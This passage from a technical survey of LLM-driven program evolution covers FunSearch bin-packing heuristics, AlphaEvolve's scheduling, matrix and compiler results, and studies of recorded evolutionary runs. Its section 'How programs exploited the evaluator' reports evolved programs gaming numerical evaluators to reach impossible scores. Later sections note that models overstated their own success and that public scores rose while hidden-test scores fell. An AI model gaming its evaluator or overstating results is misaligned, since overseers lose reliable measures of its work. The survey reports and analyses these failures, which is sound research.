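Both rows have the same bins, but c14 opens a new bin in only one of them. This difference can easily arise in practice. If the first two items have sizes 50 and 30, c14 puts them in separate bins, and their order of arrival determines which row applies.

Herrmann and Pallez say that they got no further than this line by reading the code. They could see that a bin scores highly if it is nearly empty and the bin before it is nearly full. This suggested a comparison with WorstFit, so they ran both rules on 50,000 items and compared their choices one by one. When both rules used a partly filled bin, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin where WorstFit did not. Herrmann and Pallez found that in most of those cases, WorstFit would have left a gap of less than about 20.

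Roughly, c14 takes an exact fit if there is one. Otherwise it uses WorstFit among the bins that would have more than about 20 left, and opens a new bin if there are none. This is close to the strategy of c12, but the threshold doesn't appear in c14's code, which contains no numbers except 1, 2 and 3 and never compares the remaining gap with a limit. The threshold emerges from the way c14 fills a long list of bins over time, and Herrmann and Pallez conclude that finding it took the same kind of experiment as studying a black box.

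Their summary is also only approximate, as they acknowledge. In the second row of the table, the bin with 70 left would have a gap of 30 after packing, so by their summary c14 should use that bin, but it opens a new one.

### The EoH function and its description

The best heuristic from EoH scores each bin without looking at its neighbours. With g = b − s for the gap after packing, its formula is

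score = b / ((e^g + 0.7)·e^g) + (s/b)·√g + 0.3

with 0.8 in place of 0.3 if g is more than three times the item size. Herrmann and Pallez find it less opaque than c14 but still largely hard to explain.

Some algebra helps here. The first term is large for a gap of 0 or 1 and almost vanishes above 3. The second term equals s√g/(g + s), which is largest when the gap is as big as the item. These are the scores for an item of 40 when the capacity is 100:

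| Space left before packing | Gap after packing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 | 5.69 |
| 42 | 2 | 2.35 |
| 60 | 20 | 3.28 |
| 70 | 30 | 3.43 |
| 80 | 40 | 3.46 |
| 100 (empty) | 60 | 3.40 |

The function takes an almost exact fit if it can. Otherwise, it chooses a partly filled bin over an empty one only if the gap left would be more than about 27. The second term has the same value for a gap of g as for a gap of s²/g, and an empty bin leaves a gap of c − s, so the threshold is s²/(c − s), or 1,600/60 in this case. For an item of 30, the threshold is only about 13. For items of 50 or more, the function opens a new bin unless the fit is nearly exact. The strategy is again to accept tight fits and avoid small gaps, but the threshold now depends on the size of the item, and it is much less clear why that should help.

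The thought that EoH produced for this heuristic lists the parts of the formula, a "weighted average of the utilization ratio, dynamic adjustment, and an exponentially decaying factor", but a reader could not use it to predict which bin the function will choose. One comment in the published code is wrong. It describes the adjustment of 0.3 or 0.8 as a term to "penalize large bins", but bins with a lot of space get the higher value, and since each item goes into the bin with the highest score, the adjustment favours them. With a capacity of 100, the adjustment matters only for items smaller than 25.

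### What counts as interpretable here

Herrmann and Pallez use Kim and colleagues' definition of interpretability, which requires correct and efficient prediction. They ask whether someone reading the code could have predicted that it would beat BestFit, and answer no for both c14 and the EoH function.

This test is harder than the definition requires, because it involves predicting how well a heuristic will do over thousands of items, not just which bin it will choose. Even BestFit, which is a single line of code, might fail it, since mathematicians had to do a good deal of work to establish how BestFit performs on average. However, c14 also does badly on the easier test of predicting which bin it will choose. A reader can calculate the choice correctly, as in the table above, but needs the contents of every available bin in the right order, and no short rule reliably gives the same answer.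 The heuristic is readable, and a reader can simulate it for a short list, but can hardly predict it efficiently.

### A rule with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez replaced all three programs with one rule, which has two adjustable thresholds, a and b:

```
if some bin would have at most a left: use the fullest such bin
else if some open bin would have at least b left: choose among those bins
else: open a new bin
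```

They tried FirstFit, BestFit and WorstFit for the choice in the second line. They tested many values of a and b for each kind of data and kept the best combination.

| Data | Best version of the rule | Gain over evolved programs | Gain over BestFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | FirstFit, a = 5, b = 24 | 0.71% over c12 | 2.71% |
| Weibull | WorstFit, a = 1, b = 21 | 0.12% over c14, 0.15% over EoH | 3.39% |

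The gains are average reductions in the number of bins over 1,000 lists. The rule is slightly better than the evolved programs and much easier to explain. But the evolved programs had already achieved most of the improvement over BestFit, and nearly all of it on the Weibull data.

The rule works under two conditions, which also explain why the evolved programs work. First, small items must be rare, because otherwise they could fill the small gaps. The uniform data have no items below 20, and in the Weibull data such items make up only 8.4%. Second, there must be many items, because avoiding a small gap means keeping a larger one open, which helps only if a suitable item arrives later. With fewer than 90 items, BestFit does better than c12 on average, and c14 needs an even longer list to outperform BestFit.

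When the first condition fails badly, the rule can waste many bins. If every item is tiny, each bin stops filling when it has about b units left, so the rule may use up to c/(c − b) times as many bins as necessary. With a capacity of 100 and b = 21, that is about 27% too many. Someone who understands the rule can foresee this waste.

### Outside the training data

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) ran a much broader test in *Beyond the Hype*, comparing five evolved heuristics with five classical rules on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. BestFit came first overall and won or tied on ten of the datasets. Of the three programs that Herrmann and Pallez studied, c12 came second, the EoH function eighth and c14 last. On average, c14 used 113% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 5.85% more for BestFit.

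The heuristic c12 probably did well because it fell back on a sound classical rule, so its good result does not necessarily mean that it had learned something general. Nine of the datasets have capacities of 1,000 or more, and on those most bins will have more than 21 units left after packing. In that case c12 gives them all the same score and chooses the first, exactly as FirstFit does. A reader of the code could have predicted this, but the four lines of c14 contain no comparable sign that it would fail.

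Liu and colleagues had also tested how well their heuristic generalised, but they changed only the capacity and the number of items, and still drew item sizes from the same Weibull distribution. In those tests the EoH function averaged 1.18% above the lower bound, compared with 60.27% for a heuristic they had evolved without thoughts. On the broader benchmark, the heuristic evolved without thoughts came fourth, ahead of the EoH function. A ranking on one family of data is therefore a poor guide to performance on others.

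Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the five evolved heuristics by tuning the numbers in their code. They found no better settings for the heuristic evolved without thoughts. For the other four, tuning changed the average excess over the whole benchmark by no more than 2.5%, and it made c12 and the EoH function worse. They suggest that no amount of tuning could make such specialised heuristics general. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because they tuned each heuristic on the kind of data it had evolved on, not on the new datasets. Herrmann and Pallez did retune their rule's two thresholds for each new distribution, and the rule then beat both the classical rules and the evolved programs on every distribution they tried. But these were all uniform or Weibull distributions that suited the rule, and they did not retune the evolved programs.

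### How much the simple rule owes to the evolved programs

Herrmann and Pallez argue that FunSearch's bin packing results are not a mathematical discovery, partly because nobody seems to have studied these particular problems before. Earlier work usually assumed that the distribution of item sizes was unknown, or that sizes were uniform starting from zero. If items can be arbitrarily small, even a small gap may eventually be filled, so there is less reason to avoid leaving one. FunSearch therefore beat a general-purpose rule on a special case, where there was no specialised human method to compare it with. Herrmann and Pallez add that all their experiments, including the search for good thresholds, take a few minutes on a laptop.

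But that search was quick only because they already knew what form the rule should take. They concede that knowing in advance that something better than BestFit existed may have helped, but they call this informed exploration rather than insight from the language model.

The evolved code probably contributed more than that. Herrmann and Pallez write that the patterns they identified were not explicit in the programs and emerged from studying their behaviour. This is true of c14, but c12 explicitly contains the thresholds 7 and 21. In their talk, they simplified c12, replaced its two numbers with adjustable parameters, and arrived at the FirstFit version of their rule. They also suggested setting the parameters to a = x/3 and b = x + 1, where x is the size of the smallest item. For x = 20 this gives 6.7 and 21, almost exactly the numbers in c12.

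The talk was also milder than the later paper. Its closing slide calls the evolved heuristics "(not that easily ?) interpretable" and says that explaining them still takes human expertise. The later paper rejects outright the claim that c14 is interpretable, but accepts that its own study seems to support the process Romera-Paredes and colleagues proposed, in which a program suggests a solution and researchers examine it for useful features.

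The FunSearch team does not appear to have published a reply. Fawzi's slides from June 2026 still list online bin packing as an application of FunSearch and do not mention the criticism.

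## AlphaEvolve and the evolution of larger programs

FunSearch evolved single functions of at most 10 to 20 lines, and readers struggled to explain even the four lines of c14. Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files that can be hundreds of lines long. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied it to open mathematical problems and to Google's own computing systems. Some of the results are much easier to read than others.

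### What AlphaEvolve changed

The user supplies a working program, an evaluator and comments that mark which parts of the program may change. Each prompt contains earlier programs and their scores, and can also include background from the user, such as equations or papers. The language model usually returns a diff, a list of edits that each give a passage of the current code and its replacement. One response can therefore change several functions without changing the rest of the file.

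FunSearch relied on one fast model, while AlphaEvolve combined two. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many candidates quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally made better suggestions. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of model calls, far fewer than FunSearch. Because it had fewer candidates to test, it could use around 100 hours of computing time on each one.

To save evaluation time, AlphaEvolve tests programs in stages. A new program first runs on small, easy tests and moves to harder ones only if it does well. The evaluator can also return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising for several scores often improves the one the user cares about, perhaps because programs that do well on different measures give the model more varied examples. A language model can provide one of these scores by grading a quality such as simplicity. Users can therefore select for programs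 that look simple, but this grade does not test whether a person can predict what a program will do.

Novikov and colleagues tested these changes on a matrix multiplication problem by removing them one at a time. The results got worse without evolution, without background in the prompt, without the larger model, and when only one function could change.

### Open versions, and systems that also train the model

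AlphaEvolve is closed-source, but other developers have built open systems based on the same design. Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve in 2025, and ShinkaEvolve, by Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, is designed to find good programs with fewer samples from the model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that combines islands with open-weight models. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and it beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine when all three had the same budget. Its developers made these comparisons themselves, and they compared the programs' scores, not their readability.

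In these systems, as in FunSearch, progress accumulates only in the database. EvoTune, by Surina and colleagues, and ThetaEvolve also update the language model during the search, in EvoTune's case by reinforcement learning. Some of the progress then goes into the model's weights, so a program's lineage is a less complete record of where its ideas came from. Novikov and colleagues say more work is needed to find out whether such training helps in searches as large as AlphaEvolve's.

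### A scheduling rule short enough to analyse

Borg, the scheduler for Google's data centres, assigns incoming jobs to machines. Each job needs processor capacity (CPU) and memory, so the task resembles bin packing with two sizes for every item. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free CPU, no new job can use that CPU, which engineers call stranded.

An early version of AlphaEvolve started from the rule then in use and evolved a new one for ranking machines. Let x be the share of a machine's free CPU that the job would take, and y the share of its free memory. The whole rule is

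score = −(x + y + y/x + x/y)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score, although it also weighs other objectives. For a job that needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory, three machines might score as follows:

| Free CPUs | Free memory | x | y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 |
| 8 | 5 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.56 |
| 16 | 32 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 |

The job goes to the third machine. The second ranks last because the job would leave it with six free CPUs but only 1 GB of free memory, so most of those CPUs would probably be stranded.

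The sum y/x + x/y equals 2 when the shares are equal and grows as they move apart, so the rule favors machines where the job would take equal shares of the free CPU and memory. The sum x + y also favors machines with plenty of room. A machine that the job would fill exactly scores −4, so the rule does not favor tight fits as c12 does. If one share is more than about 3.7 times the other, the machine ranks below every machine with equal shares, however full those are.

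The published code calls x and y "residual", which normally means what is left over, but they measure what the job takes. A reader who trusted the names would get the rule backwards, but the formula is short enough to check directly.

How much capacity the rule saves depends on Google's jobs and machines, so the formula alone is not enough to predict it. Novikov and colleagues measured the savings in a simulator that replays past workloads, then on recent workloads the search had not used. After Google introduced the rule everywhere, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise have been stranded. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that by May 2025 the rule had been in production for over a year.

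Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning because its rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for the comparison and did not test how well engineers understood the rule. The claim that it is easier to interpret is still plausible, since a reader can work out on paper which choices the rule favors.

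### Checking a result without reading the program

The textbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of single numbers. Strassen's 1969 method uses 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 and works for complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but unlike AlphaEvolve's, they cannot be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

The new method is a list of 48 products. Each is a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix times a weighted sum of entries from the second, and weighted sums of these products give the entries of the answer. To check the list, a computer expands all the products and compares 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. The check is exact because the search had rounded the weights to integers or half-integers, and it doesn't depend on how the list was produced.

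The program that produced it is a long optimisation routine, which AlphaEvolve built from a standard one through 15 mutations. It adds random noise in several places, cyclically varies a limit on the weights, and penalises weights that are far from integers or half-integers. One part of this penalty seems odd because it counts only the smaller of the errors in a complex weight's real and imaginary parts, so 0.5 + 0.3i gets no penalty from it. A reader can spot this but can hardly tell whether it is a mistake or helps the search, though the 48 products are correct in either case.

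AlphaEvolve also edited compiler-generated code. Google's XLA compiler translates a program through several intermediate forms, which exist for debugging and which developers do not normally edit. AlphaEvolve edited these forms for the attention operation of a large language model, making the central routine 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. The evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Confirming that the code computed the same function as before is a narrower task than explaining why it ran faster.

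| Evolved artefact | Form | Grounds for trusting it | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling rule | One short formula | It only ranks machines that can run the job | 0.7% of computing capacity |
| Matrix multiplication method | A list of 48 products | Exact arithmetic | One multiplication fewer than before |
| Rule for splitting large matrix products into blocks | Ordinary code | It leaves the arithmetic unchanged | 23% faster on average |
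| Circuit in a Google AI chip | A small edit in the language chip engineers use | Verification and review by the designers | Fewer bits in the circuit |
| Attention routine | Compiler output | Random tests, then expert review | 32% faster |

Only in the first row does the published code also explain the behaviour.

### Evolving a search or a construction

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and two colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They used it in two ways, which differ greatly in what a reader can learn from the evolved program.

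In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that looks for a good object of one fixed size. The program receives the best object found so far and a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates, with little compute spent on each. Early programs tend to make large changes, and later ones make fine adjustments. The final object often comes from a whole series of programs, so it can't be understood from the last program alone. Georgiev and colleagues accept that these programs are hard to interpret, and suggest studying the object instead.

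This worked well for one problem, in which AlphaEvolve had to find polynomials that ruled out certain inequalities. It ruled out fewer than the researchers expected. When they looked at its polynomials, they realised they had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions, that the roots must sum to zero. They then conjectured two sharper inequalities, which the mathematician Tang later proved. But an object can be as hard to understand as the program that found it. For another problem, AlphaEvolve's best answer was a highly irregular function made of 50,000 steps.

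In generalizer mode, the program must build the object for any size n, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues found that programs generalised better when AlphaEvolve was given earlier solutions only for small n, which seemed to encourage simpler ideas.

They tested this mode on a classic puzzle, in which n equal blocks of length 1 must be stacked to extend as far as possible over the edge of a table without falling. The prompt gave only a scoring function and did not name the puzzle. Within one or two rounds, AlphaEvolve wrote a correct program that worked down from the top block, placing each one according to the average position of those above it. The next version replaced this with a formula. The top block reaches Hₙ/2 past the edge, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For four blocks, this is 25/24, slightly more than the length of a block. Both programs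 give the same positions, apart from tiny safety margins, but the second also shows that the overhang can grow without limit, which the score could hardly have rewarded.

Asking for readable programs does not always produce ones that are easy to analyse. To spread electrons over a sphere with the least energy, the researchers asked for short, readable programs that worked for many different numbers of electrons. Most of the resulting programs still ended with a few steps of numerical optimisation, which makes it hard to prove anything about them for large numbers of electrons.

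### From an evolved program to a proof

The finite-field Kakeya problem shows how a general construction can lead to a proof. The problem uses arithmetic modulo a prime p, so three-dimensional space has only p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the goal is to make one as small as possible. Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode and scored each program on many large primes.

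One evolved construction works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Let g = (p − 1)/4, and call a number a square if it equals some number squared modulo p, including 0. The set consists of three parts:

- all points (x, y, z) for which x² + y + z + g and x² + y − z + g are both squares;
- all points (0, y, z) for which y + z² is a square;
- all points (0, y, 0).

A reader can verify that it contains all the necessary lines. A line in direction (1, a, b) consists of the points (t, y₀ + at, z₀ + bt). On this line, the two expressions in the first part become

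t² + (a + b)t + (y₀ + z₀ + g) and t² + (a − b)t + (y₀ − z₀ + g).

We can always choose y₀ and z₀ so that the constants in brackets at the end are ((a + b)/2)² and ((a − b)/2)². The expressions then equal (t + (a + b)/2)² and (t + (a − b)/2)², which are squares for every t, so the whole line belongs to the set. Similarly, setting y = at + a²/4 and z = t gives a line in the second part for each direction (0, a, 1). The third part is itself a line, in the one remaining direction.

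The set contains about a quarter of all points because about half of all numbers modulo p are squares and the first part imposes two such conditions. The exact count is p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8, which for p = 5 is 53 of the 125 points. The argument about lines doesn't depend on g, which only makes the first two parts overlap more. With g = 0, the set for p = 5 would have 55 points instead of 53.

Georgiev and colleagues gave the evolved program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived the formula for the size and a proof. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. AlphaProof, another Google system, then wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The improvement is small, because the first two terms of the size were already known and the only new part is the rest, which earlier work had left as an error of order p.

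In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and gave no exact formula to compare with computed sizes. The proof was also too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. After a change of variables, the evolved set matched a published one except for a smaller subspace. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, though the language model may have seen it in training.

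People contributed more to the related problem of Nikodym sets. In a Nikodym set, every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse with Deep Think. The researchers replaced them with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument, and obtained a better bound than both the evolved construction and the earlier record. Tao wrote up the proof in a separate paper.

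### How programs exploited the evaluator

FunSearch's fixed skeleton guaranteed a valid cap set, but many AlphaEvolve problems rely on numerical approximations. Georgiev and colleagues describe several cases of programs exploiting the evaluator, which they call a "cheating phenomenon".

Their first problem was to find a function that maximized a certain ratio of integrals. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a very irregular function for which errors in the estimates made the score impossibly high. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with a fixed step size, which had worked on similar problems.

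In a second case, the task was to find the smallest possible density of triangles in a large graph for each possible density of edges. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs, each of which gave one point on a chart. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But the true curve bulges upwards between some of its points, so a straight line can pass below it, through combinations of edge and triangle density that no graph can achieve. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

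The researchers noticed because the area was smaller than the proven minimum. They then replaced the straight lines with bounds that follow from each graph by itself, using the facts that the curve never falls as the edge density increases and that its slope never exceeds 3. No choice of points could then give a smaller area than the true curve, and AlphaEvolve converged to the correct answer.

In both cases, an implausibly good score exposed the problem. On an open question, nobody knows the best possible score, so a moderate exploit could go unnoticed. Georgiev and colleagues therefore also used stricter checks. For one problem, they used a fast evaluator with ordinary rounding and a slower one with exact fractions. In another, seven infinitely long cylinders all had to touch one another. AlphaEvolve could have exploited rounding errors by making cylinders nearly parallel, so that they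 met extremely far away, but the evaluator accepted only contacts inside a fixed cube.

A correct score can also mislead, and in one case reading the program showed why. AlphaEvolve searched for sets of numbers modulo p whose sums and products both take few different values. For primes near a billion, its sets seemed to beat the best known growth rate. Deep Think and the researchers worked out that the program built them by a method similar to a classical one. They concluded that the method's advantage came from the modest size of the sets and would disappear for much larger primes.

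Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Compiler rules and later use at Google

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between an evolved program and a neural network. It uses AlphaEvolve to evolve rules for LLVM, a widely used compiler. A compiler must decide whether to inline a function call, which means replacing the call with a copy of the function's code. Inlining can make the finished program larger or smaller. It can shrink the program, for instance, when a function has only one caller, because the original function can be deleted.

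The language model wrote the rule in C++ and left its numerical settings open for a separate tuning program to choose. The best rule reduced the size of a Google search application by more than 5% compared with LLVM's standard rule. On more than ten other Google programs, it saved 8.79% on average, while the neural network that Google was using for the same decision saved 8.52%. The readable rule performed at least as well as the network here, but the difference was small and the network was about two years old, so the result does not show that evolved code is better in general.

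A published version of the size rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for the standard rule. Chen and colleagues warn that a rule that also had to consider speed might be much longer. A reader can easily simulate the code for a single call. It inlines any function with fewer than 10 instructions, and any function with a single caller and at most 150 instructions. In most other cases it adds up the instructions, giving more weight to complicated ones, and compares the total with a threshold that starts at 25.

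Like c12, the rule contains code with almost no effect. It adds 80 to the threshold for functions with a single caller, with a comment describing this as a significant increase. But the rule has already inlined all such functions with up to 150 instructions, so the bonus can only apply to longer ones. It raises their threshold from 25 to 105, so they still fail unless several other bonuses apply. Each line is clear, but a reader has to follow the order of the tests to notice that the bonus has little effect.

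Chen and colleagues also evolved a rule for the order in which the compiler assigns values to the processor's registers. On a large search workload, the evolved rule gave every value the same priority. It came within 0.15% of the elaborate hand-written rule, which suggests that the hand-written priorities matter little for that workload.

Google has since extended its use of AlphaEvolve. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, Google's engineers now use the system regularly in designing AI chips. In two days it found better rules for managing a cache, a job that had taken people months. It also reduced by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. FM Logistic, an outside customer, improved its routes by 10.4%. In July 2026 AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers, according to Nawalgaria, a product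 manager at Google.

These are the company's own figures, and the report includes none of the evolved code behind them. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls one chip circuit in the report "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next generation of chips. Engineers can verify that such a circuit works even if it is hard to understand, and for circuits like this, verification may be all they need.

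## What changes during evolution, from recorded runs

An evolutionary loop can save every program it tries, along with its parent, score and prompt. When a reader cannot see why the final program works, as with AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication routine, this record might show which changes improved it.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of such records that covers 121 runs of 100 iterations each and contains 10,672 different programs. The runs used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX) and five language models. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical, such as packing circles into a square. The other ten come from programming contests run by the Japanese site AtCoder, in which programs look for good solutions to problems too hard to solve exactly. A companion software package, EvoReplay, restores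 any point in a run, so researchers can resend the same prompt or change a program and rescore it.

### Which edits raise the score

Pelleriti and colleagues read samples of the runs and sorted the edits into nine types.

| Type of edit | What changes | Example from the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Only numerical constants or settings | A slightly different cooling rate |
| Local refinement | A detail inside an existing routine | A bonus added to a scoring formula |
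| Architectural change | A core part of the algorithm | A formula replaces a scan through many candidates |
| Composition | A new part joins the existing ones | An extra kind of move in a search |
| Efficiency | The same result takes less computation | A partial sort replaces a full sort |
| Bug fix | An error disappears | A check for a failed calculation |
| Pruning | A part disappears | The last phase of a search goes |
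| Refactor | The arrangement, but not the behaviour | A definition moves to another place |
| External dependency | The program gains or loses a software library | A library for numerical optimisation |

A language model then labelled every edit, and gave two or more labels to 67% of them. As a check, the paper's first author labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of these edits. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.77 over the nine types. This is good agreement, but the first author had also drafted the categories, and an outsider might agree with the model less often.

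Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues measure this with an odds ratio, which is the odds that an edit of one type raised the score divided by the odds for all other edits. The odds are the number of edits that raised the score divided by the number that did not. The ratio was 3.58 for external dependencies, 1.61 for efficiency and 1.55 for architectural changes. If one in three other edits raised the score, for example, a ratio of 1.55 would mean that about 44% of architectural changes did.

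The highest of these figures is the least reliable, because it rests on 104 edits and external dependency was the only edit type on which the model's labels failed the human check. The paper's example of this type imports two optimisation libraries and raises the score by 0.991. But the parent appears to be an empty template with a comment asking for a program to be pasted in, so almost any working program would have scored higher. The paper's example of a refactor gained 9,248 points by moving a type definition above the code that uses it. A refactor should leave behaviour unchanged, so the parent probably did not compile. The odds ratios therefore partly measure how easy it is to improve on a bad parent.

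Among the edits that led to each run's best program, efficiency edits were 1.42 times as common as among all edits, and hyperparameter tuning was 1.27 times as common. Pelleriti and colleagues do not list architectural changes among the overrepresented types. Structural edits were more likely to improve the program they altered, but tuning also played a large part in producing the best programs.

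### Lines that the search deletes and restores

While reading the edits, Pelleriti and colleagues noticed that deleted lines often reappeared in later programs. To measure this, they compared each added line with the lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. In the median run, about 30% of added lines repeated a deleted line, typically one deleted five iterations earlier. The share of repeats grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

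One example comes from the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The program used simulated annealing, a search that accepts many bad moves at first and fewer as a "temperature" falls. One edit changed the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. Four iterations later, another edit restored the old line, and later edits deleted it and restored it once more.

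The 30% figure probably overstates how much work the search repeats. The main text describes the repeated lines as identical, but according to the appendix, the rate also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. Common lines of code, such as a closing bracket, will also recur by chance. These chance matches become more likely as deleted lines accumulate during a run, which would explain some of the increase.

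Language models seem to return to earlier program structures even without selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, a model rewrote small programs for an agent on a grid, in chains of 300 successive rewrites. The researchers accepted every valid edit, so any repetition had to come from the mutations. They compared only the structure of the programs, ignoring details such as which way the agent turns. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the edits produced a structure that had already occurred. Random branch replacement, the classic mutation in genetic programming, did not converge in a comparable way.

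The format in which a model writes its edits also affects what changes. On one contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that lines repeating a deleted line with different numbers made up 20% of the changes when a model returned a diff, but 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program. A reader therefore can't assume that a line is in the final program because the search compared it with the alternatives and found it best.

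### The tuning gap

If so many edits only adjust constants, a run's later progress might need no language model at all. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this by separating a program into its structure s and a list θ of adjustable constants, so that the whole program is s(θ). They then took a program from the middle of a run, kept its structure s₀ fixed and looked for better constants. If f is the evaluator's score, the tuning gap is

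gap = (best score of the whole run) − (maximum of f(s₀(θ)) over all θ)

A large positive gap means the run found something that tuning this program could not. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning would have done at least as well as the rest of the run.

To estimate the maximum, a language model picked up to eight constants and proposed a range for each. In the median program, six were usable. Bayesian optimisation then tried 24 combinations of values, choosing the first eight at random and the other 16 with a statistical model of how the score depends on the constants.

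Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. For 15 programs, Pelleriti and colleagues also compared the tuned score with the best score of the whole run, and tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. The biggest difference was on a Heilbronn task, where the run reached 0.521 in 100 iterations and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

Fifteen programs are too few to show how often this happens. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 15 would run from about 60% to 98%. Some of the programs may also have been close to the run's best score before tuning. The tuner could raise the number of iterations fivefold and the number of restarts tenfold, so some of the gain may come from longer computation rather than better settings.

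Another error has the opposite effect, making the gap look larger than it is. Tuning made six of the 36 programs worse, although it could have kept their original constants, so 24 trials failed to find the maximum in those cases.

Evolution still contributed to the result, because the run had produced the structure that the researchers tuned. The result suggests using the language model to propose structures and an ordinary optimiser to set the numbers, as Chen and colleagues did for their evolved compiler rules. Tuning may help less on other kinds of task. When Sim and colleagues tuned evolved bin packing heuristics, the heuristics' results on a broad benchmark changed little.

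The tuning gap means that a reader shouldn't expect an idea behind every number. The cooling rate of 0.99992 makes the program cool slowly, but its last digit is probably arbitrary. The quickest way to check is to change the constant and rerun the evaluator.

### One draw among many

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether a successful step would happen again. For each of 36 points at which a run had set a new best score, they sent the same prompt to a language model ten more times. Nearly all the resulting programs ran, but in the median case none was identical to the original. The median replayed score was 0.76 of the original.

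Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that replays broadly reproduce the gain in score but not the program. The figure of 0.76 doesn't quite support this, because it compares whole scores rather than improvements. If the parent scored 0.9 and the original child scored 1.0, a replay that scored 0.76 would be worse than the parent. In one case shown in the paper, the replays reached 0.96 of the original score, but the paper classes that result as a return to the parent.

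The test does show that the best program is one sample from the many that a prompt could have produced, so any single detail of it may be accidental. Features that several good programs share are better evidence of what the problem requires. In FunSearch's results, for example, all three of the full-size admissible sets were symmetric, and several of the bin packing heuristics avoided small gaps.

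*Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kononova and colleagues, 2025) draws runs as graphs in which each program is a point and an arrow leads from parent to child. The points are placed according to measurements of the code, such as its length and how deeply it is nested. In runs that evolved general optimisation algorithms, repeated searches mostly ended up in separate regions. Each language model also had its own coding style, so some features of an evolved program reflect the model that wrote it rather than the problem.

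### A lineage short enough to check

The lineage of a run's best program had a median of six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Most of a run's programs were on branches that did not lead to the best one. A reader can undo the four or six edits one at a time and rerun the evaluator to see what each contributed. This is the most practical benefit of a recorded history, since checking all hundred programs of a run would take far longer.

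Even a short lineage can leave much of a program's origin unexplained. One step may replace the whole program, as in the example with the empty template. Most frameworks also show the model other programs besides the parent, so an idea can come from outside the lineage. EvoTrace stores the full prompts, so readers can check for borrowed ideas.

A model's own explanations are a poor substitute for examining recorded runs. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) studied language models evolving guesses in a word game and found that they overstated their chance of success by factors of 4.8 to 9.3. Replacing the reasons given for a parent guess with unrelated text had no detectable effect on the next guesses.

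Scores along a lineage can also be misleading. AtCoder judges contest programs on private tests that the search never uses. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the evolved programs on these tests and found that, for two of the four frameworks, the private score fell while the public score rose on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's improvements raised its rating on the private tests by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's lowered its rating by 1,610.

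Run histories may look different with other models and tasks. Pelleriti and colleagues describe a typical run as a large gain followed by a long flat stretch. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 15 language models on eight tasks and found this pattern mainly in the weaker models. The stronger models made frequent small improvements to solutions that were already good. However, most of the tasks involved evolving delivery routes, prompts or equations rather than algorithms. The study also counts every improvement on the best score so far, not just those in the lineage of the winning solution.

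### Whether programs grow

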